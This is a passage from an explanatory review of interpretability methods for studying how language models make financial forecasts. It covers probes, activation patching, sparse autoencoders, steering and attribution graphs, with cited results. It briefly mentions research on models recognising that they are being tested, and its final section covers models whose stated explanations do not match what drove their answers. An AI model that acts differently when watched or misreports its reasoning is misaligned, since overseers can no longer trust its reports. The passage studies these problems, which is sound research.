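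None of these controls rules out a cue that changes from quarter to quarter along with the results. Managers tend to write more cheerfully after earnings beat expectations, so the probe may be detecting tone. Khaybullina's invented announcements would help because they vary tone and earnings surprise independently.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, calls this a main limitation. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that information.

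One way to find out is to remove the information and rerun the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a 2018 model from Google. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than always choosing the commonest label. For a logistic probe, each removal is:

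new activations = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) × w

Here w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by its activation. After the removal, this sum is zero for every text, so the probe always gives the same answer. Elazar and colleagues then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

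| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

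Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's internal states harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depended on that information. A probe could also identify where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much harm removing a property would do.

In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information may therefore have been slightly useful after all.

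To apply this to earnings, a researcher would remove the "beat" directions at one layer, let the later layers run, and check whether the log-odds of "good" fall for companies that beat the consensus. If they don't fall, the model may not use the information, or it may have used it in an earlier layer. If they do, the removal may have taken out tone as well, because the two can share a direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) is a more general critique of this use of probes. In contrast to Elazar and colleagues' result, a 2018 experiment that Belinkov describes suggests that a model did use what a probe had found. Giulianelli and others used the probe to adjust the model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

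In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options involving money. Their probe was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but changing the activations affected the choice most at layers 19 to 22. The choice may have been largely settled by layer 26, so the probe could be detecting the result of the decision rather than its cause.

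The same model's choices often did not reflect time horizons that were clearly visible in its activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had it choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in about half of the cases, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options.

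A model can also hold two versions of the same information. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year models give when asked with the year implied by their verb tenses. Prompting a model with a different year changed its stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its tenses in only 1.7%. A probe for the stated year could therefore miss the implied one. The result also adds to the reasons to doubt that a prompt can make a model forecast as if it were 2015.

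### Other objections to probes

Another problem discussed in Belinkov's review is that a probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Researchers therefore report a lower baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label or of a probe on a network with random weights. The random network sets a high baseline because even its activations carry a lot of information about the text. It also helps to compare the probe with an upper limit, such as the accuracy of a model built for the task.

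Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. A linear probe has less capacity to memorize, but it can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Some argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Others report accuracy and complexity together, so readers can see how hard the information was to extract.

Results also depend on the examples used to train the probe, and Belinkov found little research on the size of this effect. The control tasks were designed for properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole text, such as an earnings beat.

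Researchers also have to choose in advance which property to probe for. If the model's forecasts depend on how famous a company is, a probe for earnings beats will not reveal that dependence. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation because they split activations into features without needing a list of properties.

### Probing a forecaster's confidence

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out to be correct. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained for forecasting by Eternis, a company that employs some of the researchers. The model answered questions about news events, usually using several articles. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

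The table compares the probes with each model's stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar confidence.

| Model | Area under the ROC curve, probe | Area under the ROC curve, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
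| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but it was better calibrated. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, for example, it was right only 70% of the time. A user with a record of past forecasts could correct this by reading 0.93 as 0.70, without access to activations. Sarfati and colleagues corrected one model's stated confidence this way in a test on mathematics problems. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

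The probes on the GLM models did rank forecasts better. Some of the models' written reasoning already contained an answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. Without those cases, the improvement remained significant only for GLM-4.5-Air.

The probe's success doesn't show what makes a forecast likely to be right, but the supplied news is a strong candidate. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could do well by detecting whether the articles point clearly to one answer. This would fit another finding, that probes could already separate right from wrong forecasts at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

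### Probing financial text

Few studies probe models on financial text, and most of those classify text or estimate facts rather than forecast. One of the more thorough, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), used sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had marked whether each sentence was about environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 sentences for each topic. The study probed four open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and also asked each model directly. The table shows the best accuracy for each approach.

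| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Classifier using word and phrase frequencies | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier using a separate embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Small model fine-tuned for the task | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

On the same test sentences, the probes beat the models' answers in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that activations contain information missing from the models' answers. But the probes had learned from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the models had only a definition of each topic, so some of the gap may reflect what the probes learned about how the experts decided which sentences fit a topic. On governance, a classifier using only word and phrase frequencies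 came within a percentage point of the best probe, so the activations added little there.

The probes' accuracy also varied by three to five points across seven wordings of the governance prompt. A more elaborate method of finding concepts in activations did worse than the linear probe in every accuracy comparison. Hazenoot and colleagues relate this to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering models.

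### Better predictions are not explanations

Researchers can also use a language model's activations to make better predictions than the model does. Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear model to estimate the figure from the activations. The data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US companies, and regions in Europe.

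The linear model usually beat the language model's written answer, especially on less common statistics such as mortgage delinquency. For Llama 3 8B and 70B, the linear model's estimates had an average rank correlation with the true figures about 0.16 higher than that of the written answers. Fifty labelled examples were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. But linear models and small neural networks trained on some statistics did not reliably estimate others, so the activations don't seem to store all these figures in one common form.

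These were estimates of past figures, many of which may have been in the training text. The same technique can produce forecasts, as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's classifier, which predicted returns from the embeddings of headlines. In both cases, the added model learns from examples how to turn activations into an answer. Knowing why the added model succeeds doesn't explain why the language model would answer "good" to the same headline. The technique also doesn't remove look-ahead bias, because the activations for an old headline about Kodak may reflect what the language model learned about the company's later history.

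The two uses call for different standards. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that an ordinary classifier aims to predict as well as possible, while a probe measures how easily information can be extracted. A fund that only wants better forecasts can use the most powerful classifier that works on new data, and can take activations from any model. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses features from Llama 3.3 70B to analyse text that other models had written, and describes this as interpreting the data rather than the model that reads it.

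To explain a model's track record, researchers need activations from that model and a test of whether its success depends on them. Suppose a model correctly predicts the reaction to 54% of 10,000 earnings announcements made after its training cutoff. If accuracy falls to 51% when researchers remove the "beat" directions, but stays at 54% when they remove the same number of random directions, the information in the "beat" directions accounts for much of the model's success. If removing the "beat" directions changes the forecasts but accuracy stays at 54%, the model uses the information, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

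## Tracing a forecast through the model's internal features

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has thought to look for. Researchers can also work backwards from the forecast, tracing it to whole components such as attention heads, or to thousands of smaller features extracted from the activations.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution calculates each component's direct contribution to the log-odds of "good" against "bad" from the list of numbers that the component adds at the last position:

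direct contribution = component's output · (final weights for "good" − final weights for "bad")

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a head's output were just two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, and the differences in weights were 2 and 1, the head would add 0.8 to the log-odds. The method assumes the rescaling is fixed and leaves out a head's indirect effects.

A related method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix to the running list after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. Tatsat and Shater tried it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using an unfinished sentence about what the stock price of a company with good earnings would probably do. Up to layer 4, "fall" scored higher than "rise". From layer 5 the scores shifted towards "rise", which had its largest advantage in the deepest layers.

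Tatsat and Shater interpret this as the model refining its forecast from layer to layer. That interpretation depends on early layers storing information in the same form as the last one. Training fitted the final matrix to the last layer's output, so the early readings may not mean that the model ever rated a fall as more likely.

### Activation patching

Patching tests a component by changing it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, called clean and corrupted, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and lets the later layers continue:

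share restored = (patched log-odds − corrupted log-odds) ÷ (clean log-odds − corrupted log-odds)

Suppose the log-odds of "good" are 0.9 when Norvale wins the navy contract (the clean run) and −0.6 when it loses (the corrupted run). If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one raises the log-odds from −0.6 to 0.3, that output alone recovers 0.9 of the 1.5 gap between the two headlines, or 60%. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model still gives the clean answer without the head's original output. Both tests assume that the prompts differ only in the detail of interest, and neither shows what the head does on other news.

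In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), of the US lender Discover Financial Services, were early to apply both methods to finance. They studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it eight customer complaints, such as one about a payment plan refused because the customer was unemployed, and asked whether each described a fair-lending violation. The model gave "Yes" a probability of only about 3%, but that was higher than the probability of "No" every time, with average log-odds of 0.81. "Yes" was always the right answer, however, so a model that favoured "Yes" regardless of the complaint would have done as well.

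For patching, they wrote four pairs of prompts. In the clean version, a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for a larger loan than Mary, who had a score of 800 and the same income. The corrupted version replaced Mary with a second man. The log-odds of "Yes" were between 0.01 and 0.16 with Mary and between −0.07 and −0.21 without her. Even log-odds of 0.16 mean only a 54% chance of "Yes" over "No", so they were using patching to explain a very slight tendency.

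Head 7 in layer 10 pushed towards the right answer in the patching test but against it when Golgoon and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to the eight complaints. The prompts differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that one test reveals little about a head's general role.

Tatsat and Shater patched the same model on eight textbook statements, such as the statement that bond prices fall when interest rates rise. In the example they describe, the corrupted version changes the final word from "increase" to "decrease" but keeps the company's revenue growth the same, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the model responds to revenue. As in the other patching study, head 7 in layer 10 helped and head 6 in layer 9 hurt. These heads may do something general that has little to do with lending or share prices. Both studies show that patching can be run on financial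 text, but neither compares a forecast with an outcome.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heads are a coarse unit of analysis because one head can do unrelated jobs on different texts. Individual activations are also hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover these directions. It is trained on activations from one layer, and the language model stays unchanged.

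The encoder turns the activations, h, into a long list of features. For feature j:

zⱼ = f(eⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here eⱼ and bⱼ are the encoder's weights and constant for that feature, and f sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction, d, for each active feature:

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Training adjusts both parts to minimize:

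loss = squared distance between h and its reconstruction + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term penalizes feature activations, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second rebuilds h exactly, with activations that add up to 2.8. Using 2.0 of the third alone also rebuilds h exactly, and the penalty is smaller because the activations add up to only 2.0. Some versions penalize or limit the number of active features instead of penalizing the sum of their activations.

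A trained autoencoder can approximately reconstruct the model's activations from a few active features. Treating those features as the model's own concepts also requires assuming that the model stores concepts as directions and that the directions the autoencoder learns are the ones the model uses.

The features also have no labels at first. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open-weight model, using up to 16 passages for each feature. They note that people can check only a small fraction of such features by hand.

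### Steering a feature

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations and lets the model continue:

new activations = h + α × dⱼ

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a large enough value makes the model write nonsense. If raising a feature for caution makes the model choose government bonds over shares, that direction can influence the choice. But the feature may have been inactive in the original answer and so played no part in it. Removing the feature and rerunning the model would test whether it contributed. Steering also assumes that the direction represents one concept and that later layers still work properly with the altered activations.

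Tatsat and Shater steered Gemma-2B, a small Google model, while it rated sentences about companies' financial health from very negative to very positive. Raising a feature labelled as credit risk increased the number of correct "very positive" ratings from 654 to 953. They did not test an unrelated feature, which might have changed the ratings similarly. People had supplied the correct ratings, so the model improved at matching human judgments, not at forecasting.

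Tatsat and Shater's one experiment with share prices used Gemma-2B's features for news headlines as inputs to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in "up" or "down". Important features included financial terms, place names and ticker symbols. They don't give dates for the headlines or compare the tree with a baseline. A tree that relies on ticker symbols may only have learned which companies' shares rose during the sample period.

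They also used features to flag prejudice in five invented loan notes. Features labelled as bias-related made up 36% to 41% of the active features in the three notes the system flagged, but also 25% to 28% in the two neutral ones, so the labels seem to cover more than bias.

### Sorting Gemma's features into economic topics

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, by Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026, latest version November), gives a much fuller example. Three of the five researchers also wrote the study of inner confidence. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 Google model with 9 billion weights, and a ready-made autoencoder from Google DeepMind. At layer 20, the autoencoder expands 3,584 activations into 131,072 features, many of which concern topics such as recipes and sport.

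To find the economic ones, Chen and colleagues chose 46 topics, such as inflation, leverage and risk aversion, and had a GPT model write short journalistic phrases about each. They ran the phrases through Gemma and scored every feature on every topic:

score = average activation on the topic × share of the feature's above-average activation that falls on the topic

With only three topics, a feature might average 6 on inflation, 4 on monetary policy and 0 on dividends. Its mean across the three is 3.33, which it exceeds by 2.67 on inflation and 0.67 on monetary policy. Inflation accounts for 80% of the excess and scores 4.8, compared with 0.8 for monetary policy, so the feature is classified under inflation. Chen and colleagues dropped features that responded to too many topics, then kept the highest-scoring ones until they covered 80% of each topic's total score. This left 7,278 features,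 or 5.6% of the total.

The procedure never uses the news articles or share returns that the study later analyses, which protects it from one kind of look-ahead bias. But it compares each feature only across financial topics, so a feature that responds to warehouses in any context could end up under "inventory". The feature that Chen and colleagues later use for risk aversion has a public label that describes avoidance and caution in various contexts, which is much broader than a preference for safe investments.

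To address doubts about the labels, they ran a steering test in which they asked Gemma for three financial concepts while raising the activation of one feature at a time. Features grouped under derivatives produced words such as "option" and "call", and features for nearly every topic produced matching vocabulary. The test covered only the top three features for each topic, or at most 138 of the 7,278. It also shows what a feature makes the model write, which may differ from what activates the feature when the model reads.

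### Dividing a forecast among the features

Chen and colleagues gave Gemma *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each would increase or decrease one of fourteen economic variables. Gemma had to answer with a single letter for increase, decrease or uncertain. They took the log-odds of "increase" against "decrease" and calculated:

contribution of a feature = activation × gradient of the log-odds, summed over the article's tokens

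Suppose a feature for fixed income has an activation of 3.0 on one token and a gradient of 0.2. The feature adds 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the log-odds. If all other contributions summed to zero, that would raise the probability of "increase", relative to "decrease", from 50% to 65%.

Chen and colleagues call this a first-order approximation because it assumes that the gradient stays constant down to an activation of zero. If the gradient were 0.6 with the feature off and fell steadily to 0.2 at the actual activation, its average would be 0.4. Switching the feature off would then lower the log-odds by 1.2, twice the estimate. Integrated gradients would account for this change by averaging the gradient between zero and the actual activation. Chen and colleagues don't report checking their estimates by switching features off.

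The researchers averaged the contributions by month and grouped the topics into five themes. The table shows the leading theme for three of the forecasts. The fourth column gives the share that theme would have if all 46 topics contributed equally, which is its number of topics divided by 46.

| Forecast | Leading theme | Its share | Share if topics were equal | Main topics within the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
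| Interest rate on AAA bonds | Financial markets and instruments | 31% | 20% | Fixed income (60%) |
| Real consumption | Macro-finance and economics | 34% | 20% | GDP (48%), quantitative easing (24%) |
| Real nonresidential investment | Corporate finance | 61% | 28% | Investments (48%), capital expenditure (21%) |

The pattern makes economic sense and is clearest for business investment. Every forecast used the same articles, so the differences in the topics' shares come from the question. But the shares leave out the 94% of features that were not chosen, which could include ones a forecast depended on, such as features for an article's gloomy tone or a famous company's name. Each topic's score is also a weighted average of its features' contributions, not their total, so corporate finance's 61% share does not mean that it supplied 61% of the investment forecast. The scan agreed only partly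 with the topics that Gemma listed as important.

Chen and colleagues checked that Gemma's forecasts were reasonable by comparing them with surveys of professional forecasters and, for the S&P 500, individual investors. The correlation with professional forecasts was 0.59 for nonresidential investment, 0.47 for economic growth and 0.42 for consumption. The correlations for the AAA bond rate (0.09) and industrial production (−0.16) were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues consider the results for thirteen of the fourteen variables broadly in line with a study by Bybee (2023), which used GPT-3.5.

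These correlations measure agreement with forecasters, who are often wrong, so they aren't evidence of predictive success. All the articles predate Gemma. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the agreement with the surveys, but say they wanted to break the forecasts down, not show that the forecasts were accurate. That is fair, but the scan doesn't show whether a contribution reflects economic reasoning about an article or recall of what happened next.

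### Correcting the Treasury bill forecast

The exception was the three-month Treasury bill rate, for which the correlation was −0.40. Most of the mismatch came from the 2008 financial crisis, when Gemma predicted that the rate would rise and professional forecasters predicted that it would fall. Given a one-sentence prompt about a housing crisis, Gemma wrote that investors would rush into safe Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because stronger demand raises a bill's price and lowers its yield. The explanation also leaves out the central bank, which cuts rates in a crisis.

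Chen and colleagues amplified the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds, using the same strength for every article and month. The steered forecasts fell in 2008 and closely followed the changes in the survey. In response to the housing prompt, Gemma now predicted that central banks would cut rates to stimulate the economy.

This shows that the feature can move the forecast in the right direction, but not that neglecting the central bank caused the error. Any feature that lowered the rate forecast would have helped in 2008, and Chen and colleagues knew the right answer when they chose the correction. Steering the model with the same feature on news from 2022, when US rates rose steeply, would show whether the feature improves how the model handles monetary policy or just lowers its forecasts.

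### Steering compared with prompting

Researchers who simulate investors often tell a model to be, say, 20% more risk-averse. Chen and colleagues compared such instructions with steering by having Gemma choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. The probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly as they raised the caution feature, but jumped under the written instructions. The jumps persisted when the instructions changed in steps of a few percent. They also appeared with GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model, so they aren't peculiar to Gemma.

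Some of the smoothness comes from the design. For these choices, Chen and colleagues set the steering strength to the amount they calculated would move the probability a given part of the way towards its limit, so equal steps in strength should produce roughly equal steps in probability. They did not calibrate the strength this way for the written percentages.

When Chen and colleagues told Gemma to be 100% more risk-averse, features for other topics also shifted, and the largest of these shifts was about half the size of the shift in risk aversion. Steering, in which the researcher adds a single direction at one layer, changed other features much less. That result is almost guaranteed at the layer where the direction is added, so it would be fairer to compare features several layers later.

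A second experiment gives better evidence that the side effects matter. Gemma had to choose between projects worth $12 million and $7 million with the same risk, so risk aversion was irrelevant. Strong enough instructions still made Gemma choose the $7 million project, but steering never did. A similar question about bond prices and interest rates gave the same result. A change in a model's forecast after an instruction to "be cautious" is therefore poor evidence that caution caused the change.

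Chen and colleagues also steered Gemma while it classified 2.1 million short Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024 as positive or negative for a company's shares. Without steering, Gemma classified 67.6% as positive. Lowering a feature for positive sentiment gradually reduced that share to 58.4%, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the classifications rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting Gemma to be less optimistic cut the positive share to 0.2% or less, which made the classifications almost useless.

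The rise to 4.51 suggests that optimism was reducing the portfolio's return. But Chen and colleagues tried six steering strengths on the same data, so some of the gain may be luck. To check, they would need to choose the strength using earlier years and test it on later ones.

### Predicting returns from labelled features

The final experiment uses Gemma's features without prompting the model for an answer. Each year, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the previous four years of overnight alerts to learn which features were associated with rising share prices. Each day, they bought the fifth of companies with the highest predicted probabilities of a rise and sold short the lowest fifth, holding both from the market's opening to its close. For comparison, they did the same with dense embeddings from Gemma's last layer.

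| Input to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embeddings | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| 500 labelled features | 4.50 | 1.90 | 51.38% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The labelled features contain useful information about returns, which partly answers the worry about the features left out. The comparison of 5.22 with 3.67 is harder to interpret because the autoencoder features come from layer 20 and the dense embeddings from the last layer, so both the representation and the layer differ. In Buckmann and colleagues' study of economic statistics, the best activations also came from before the last layer. Testing dense activations from layer 20 would show whether the autoencoder adds anything.

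Another problem with the rows for 10, 50 and 500 features is that Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their average importance across all the training periods, so the choice of features for 2019 used later data. The row for all 7,278 features doesn't have this problem.

Accuracy is weak throughout. Shares rose after only 48.7% of the alerts, so always predicting a fall would have been correct up to 51.3% of the time, about as often as the best model. The portfolio can still profit because it depends on ranking companies against each other. But much of the return must come from small companies, since weighting by size cuts the ratio from 5.22 to 1.99. Chen and colleagues report no results after trading costs.

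Memorization may also have helped the forecasts. Google released Gemma 2 in mid-2024, so its training text could cover most of the test period, which starts in 2019. Its activations for older alerts may therefore reflect news published after those alerts.

Chen and colleagues reply that both kinds of input come from the same model, so any contamination affects both. They also cite evidence from Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025) that smaller models are less likely to memorize daily returns. The first argument supports the comparison better than it supports the 5.22 figure, and it assumes that layer 20 and the last layer contain equal amounts of memorized information. Separate results for late 2024 would be more convincing.

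The ten most important features were mostly about macroeconomics and financial markets, but they explain the regression's predictions, not Gemma's own outputs. Gemma is also small and dated. Chen and colleagues point out that it matches or exceeds established benchmarks in financial applications, but a current closed model may still use different features to make its forecasts.

### Attribution graphs

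The brain scan connects each feature to the answer but not to other features. It can't show, for example, that a feature for a lost contract activated one for falling revenue, which raised the score for "bad". Attribution graphs are meant to map such chains.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates a feed-forward block, predicting the block's output from its input through a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. They then replace the model's feed-forward blocks with these features. For each prompt, they hold the attention patterns and rescaling at their actual values and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. This makes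 the influence of one feature on another a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Their usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

One graph shows how an 18-layer model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. After the opening "N", the model wrote "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter, and from those features to "DAG".

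Anthropic also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Willison (2025) highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. In May 2025, Anthropic made the method available for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

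*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that read images, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares them with a model's written reasoning. People take a long time to label the features in a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that language models can produce useful labels, though it tested only one model, on 15 reference graphs.

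*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) of whether models plan rhymes. In their study, a feature counts as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before the model writes it and causally affects that word. Researchers could apply the same two tests to a claim that a model forecasts by estimating a company's future revenue.

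The graphs describe the replacement model more directly than the original model. Without error terms, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts for the 18-layer model. Error terms make the outputs match exactly, but only by adding back the difference. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally matched the graph, with some deviations.

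Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from "contract" to the end of a headline, but not why the model attended to "contract". *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also cites Lange and others, who argue that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. One reason to expect this is that a feature can write to many layers at once, so the penalty on activity can favour one feature over a chain of two, even if the model computes the result in two steps.

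Prompt length is a practical obstacle to tracing forecasts from financial news. *CodeCircuit* skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. The Reuters alerts average 86 characters and would fit within that limit, but a newspaper article would not. None of these studies traces a financial forecast. Each graph also covers only one prompt.

### Do the features belong to the model?

Doubts about sparse autoencoders themselves are growing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and tested whether four leading designs could recover them. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The autoencoders found the most common features but missed nearly all the rare ones. In finance,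 an autoencoder could find a feature for "earnings" but miss one for an unusual kind of default.

They then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with one part fixed at random values or held close to them. On a scale where 1 is best, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to interpret, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The constrained autoencoders could still train their other parts, so their features weren't arbitrary. But since they scored about as well as normal ones, a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

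This matters for the brain scan because it relies on similar evidence: sensible labels, matching vocabulary under steering and good predictions. Repeating the scan with a partly random autoencoder would show how much of the result depends on learned features. Repeating it with another normally trained autoencoder would test whether the same features reappear, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that they will.

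Other negative results concern the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts not seen in training, and the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that adding autoencoders to simpler classifiers did not consistently improve performance. They list a few successes by others, such as removing a bias from a classifier, but note that each study examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

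The researchers draw different lessons from this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that ran the classifier study, says that future SAEs may prove useful even if current ones are not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the DeepMind team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now tests methods on concrete tasks. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

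Simple steering doesn't require an autoencoder. A researcher can average the model's activations on cautious texts, subtract the average for reckless texts, and add the difference to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues compared their features with prompts and dense embeddings, but not with directions computed this way. The phrases they generated would be enough to compute a direction for each of the 46 topics. Researchers could then repeat the Treasury bill correction and the project choice with these directions to test whether the autoencoder does any better.

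## Testing the model's own explanation

Patching, feature scans and attribution graphs all require the model's weights. Asking a model to explain its answer requires only another prompt, so it works on any closed model. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the computation that produced the forecast. In the Norvale example, the model's stated reason was the navy contract, although replacing the company's name changed the forecast much more.

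A researcher can test a model's explanation of its answer by changing a factor the model cites, or one it leaves out, and seeing whether the answer changes. Another test is to compare the stated reasons with measurements of what drove the answer.

### Changing a factor the model cites

If a model's explanation gives the navy contract as the main reason for its forecast, removing the contract should change the forecast more than removing anything else. As with any deletion, an unchanged forecast isn't conclusive, because other cues can provide the same information.

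Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLitmus*, ran a test of this kind on ten language models. Each case combined a series of past figures with an event, such as a share's price history and a piece of company news, or traffic readings and a road accident. The model had to predict the response and explain its prediction. Gong and colleagues then changed either the figures or the event so that the right answer changed too, and ran both versions separately. They calculated:

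supported share = pairs where the model cites the changed factor and gets both versions right ÷ all pairs where it cites the changed factor

In the traffic cases, most models cited the changed factor more than 90% of the time, but the supported share stayed below 22%.

That figure includes both unfaithful explanations and poor forecasts. A model that relies on the traffic readings but misjudges their effect in one version still counts as unsupported. The finance cases provide clearer evidence. If a model is right on half the cases in each version and its errors are unrelated, it should get both versions right in about a quarter of pairs. A model that ignores the change gives the same answer twice and never gets both right. When the price history changed, all ten models got both versions right less often than expected from their accuracy on each version, so they probably ignored many of the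 changes.

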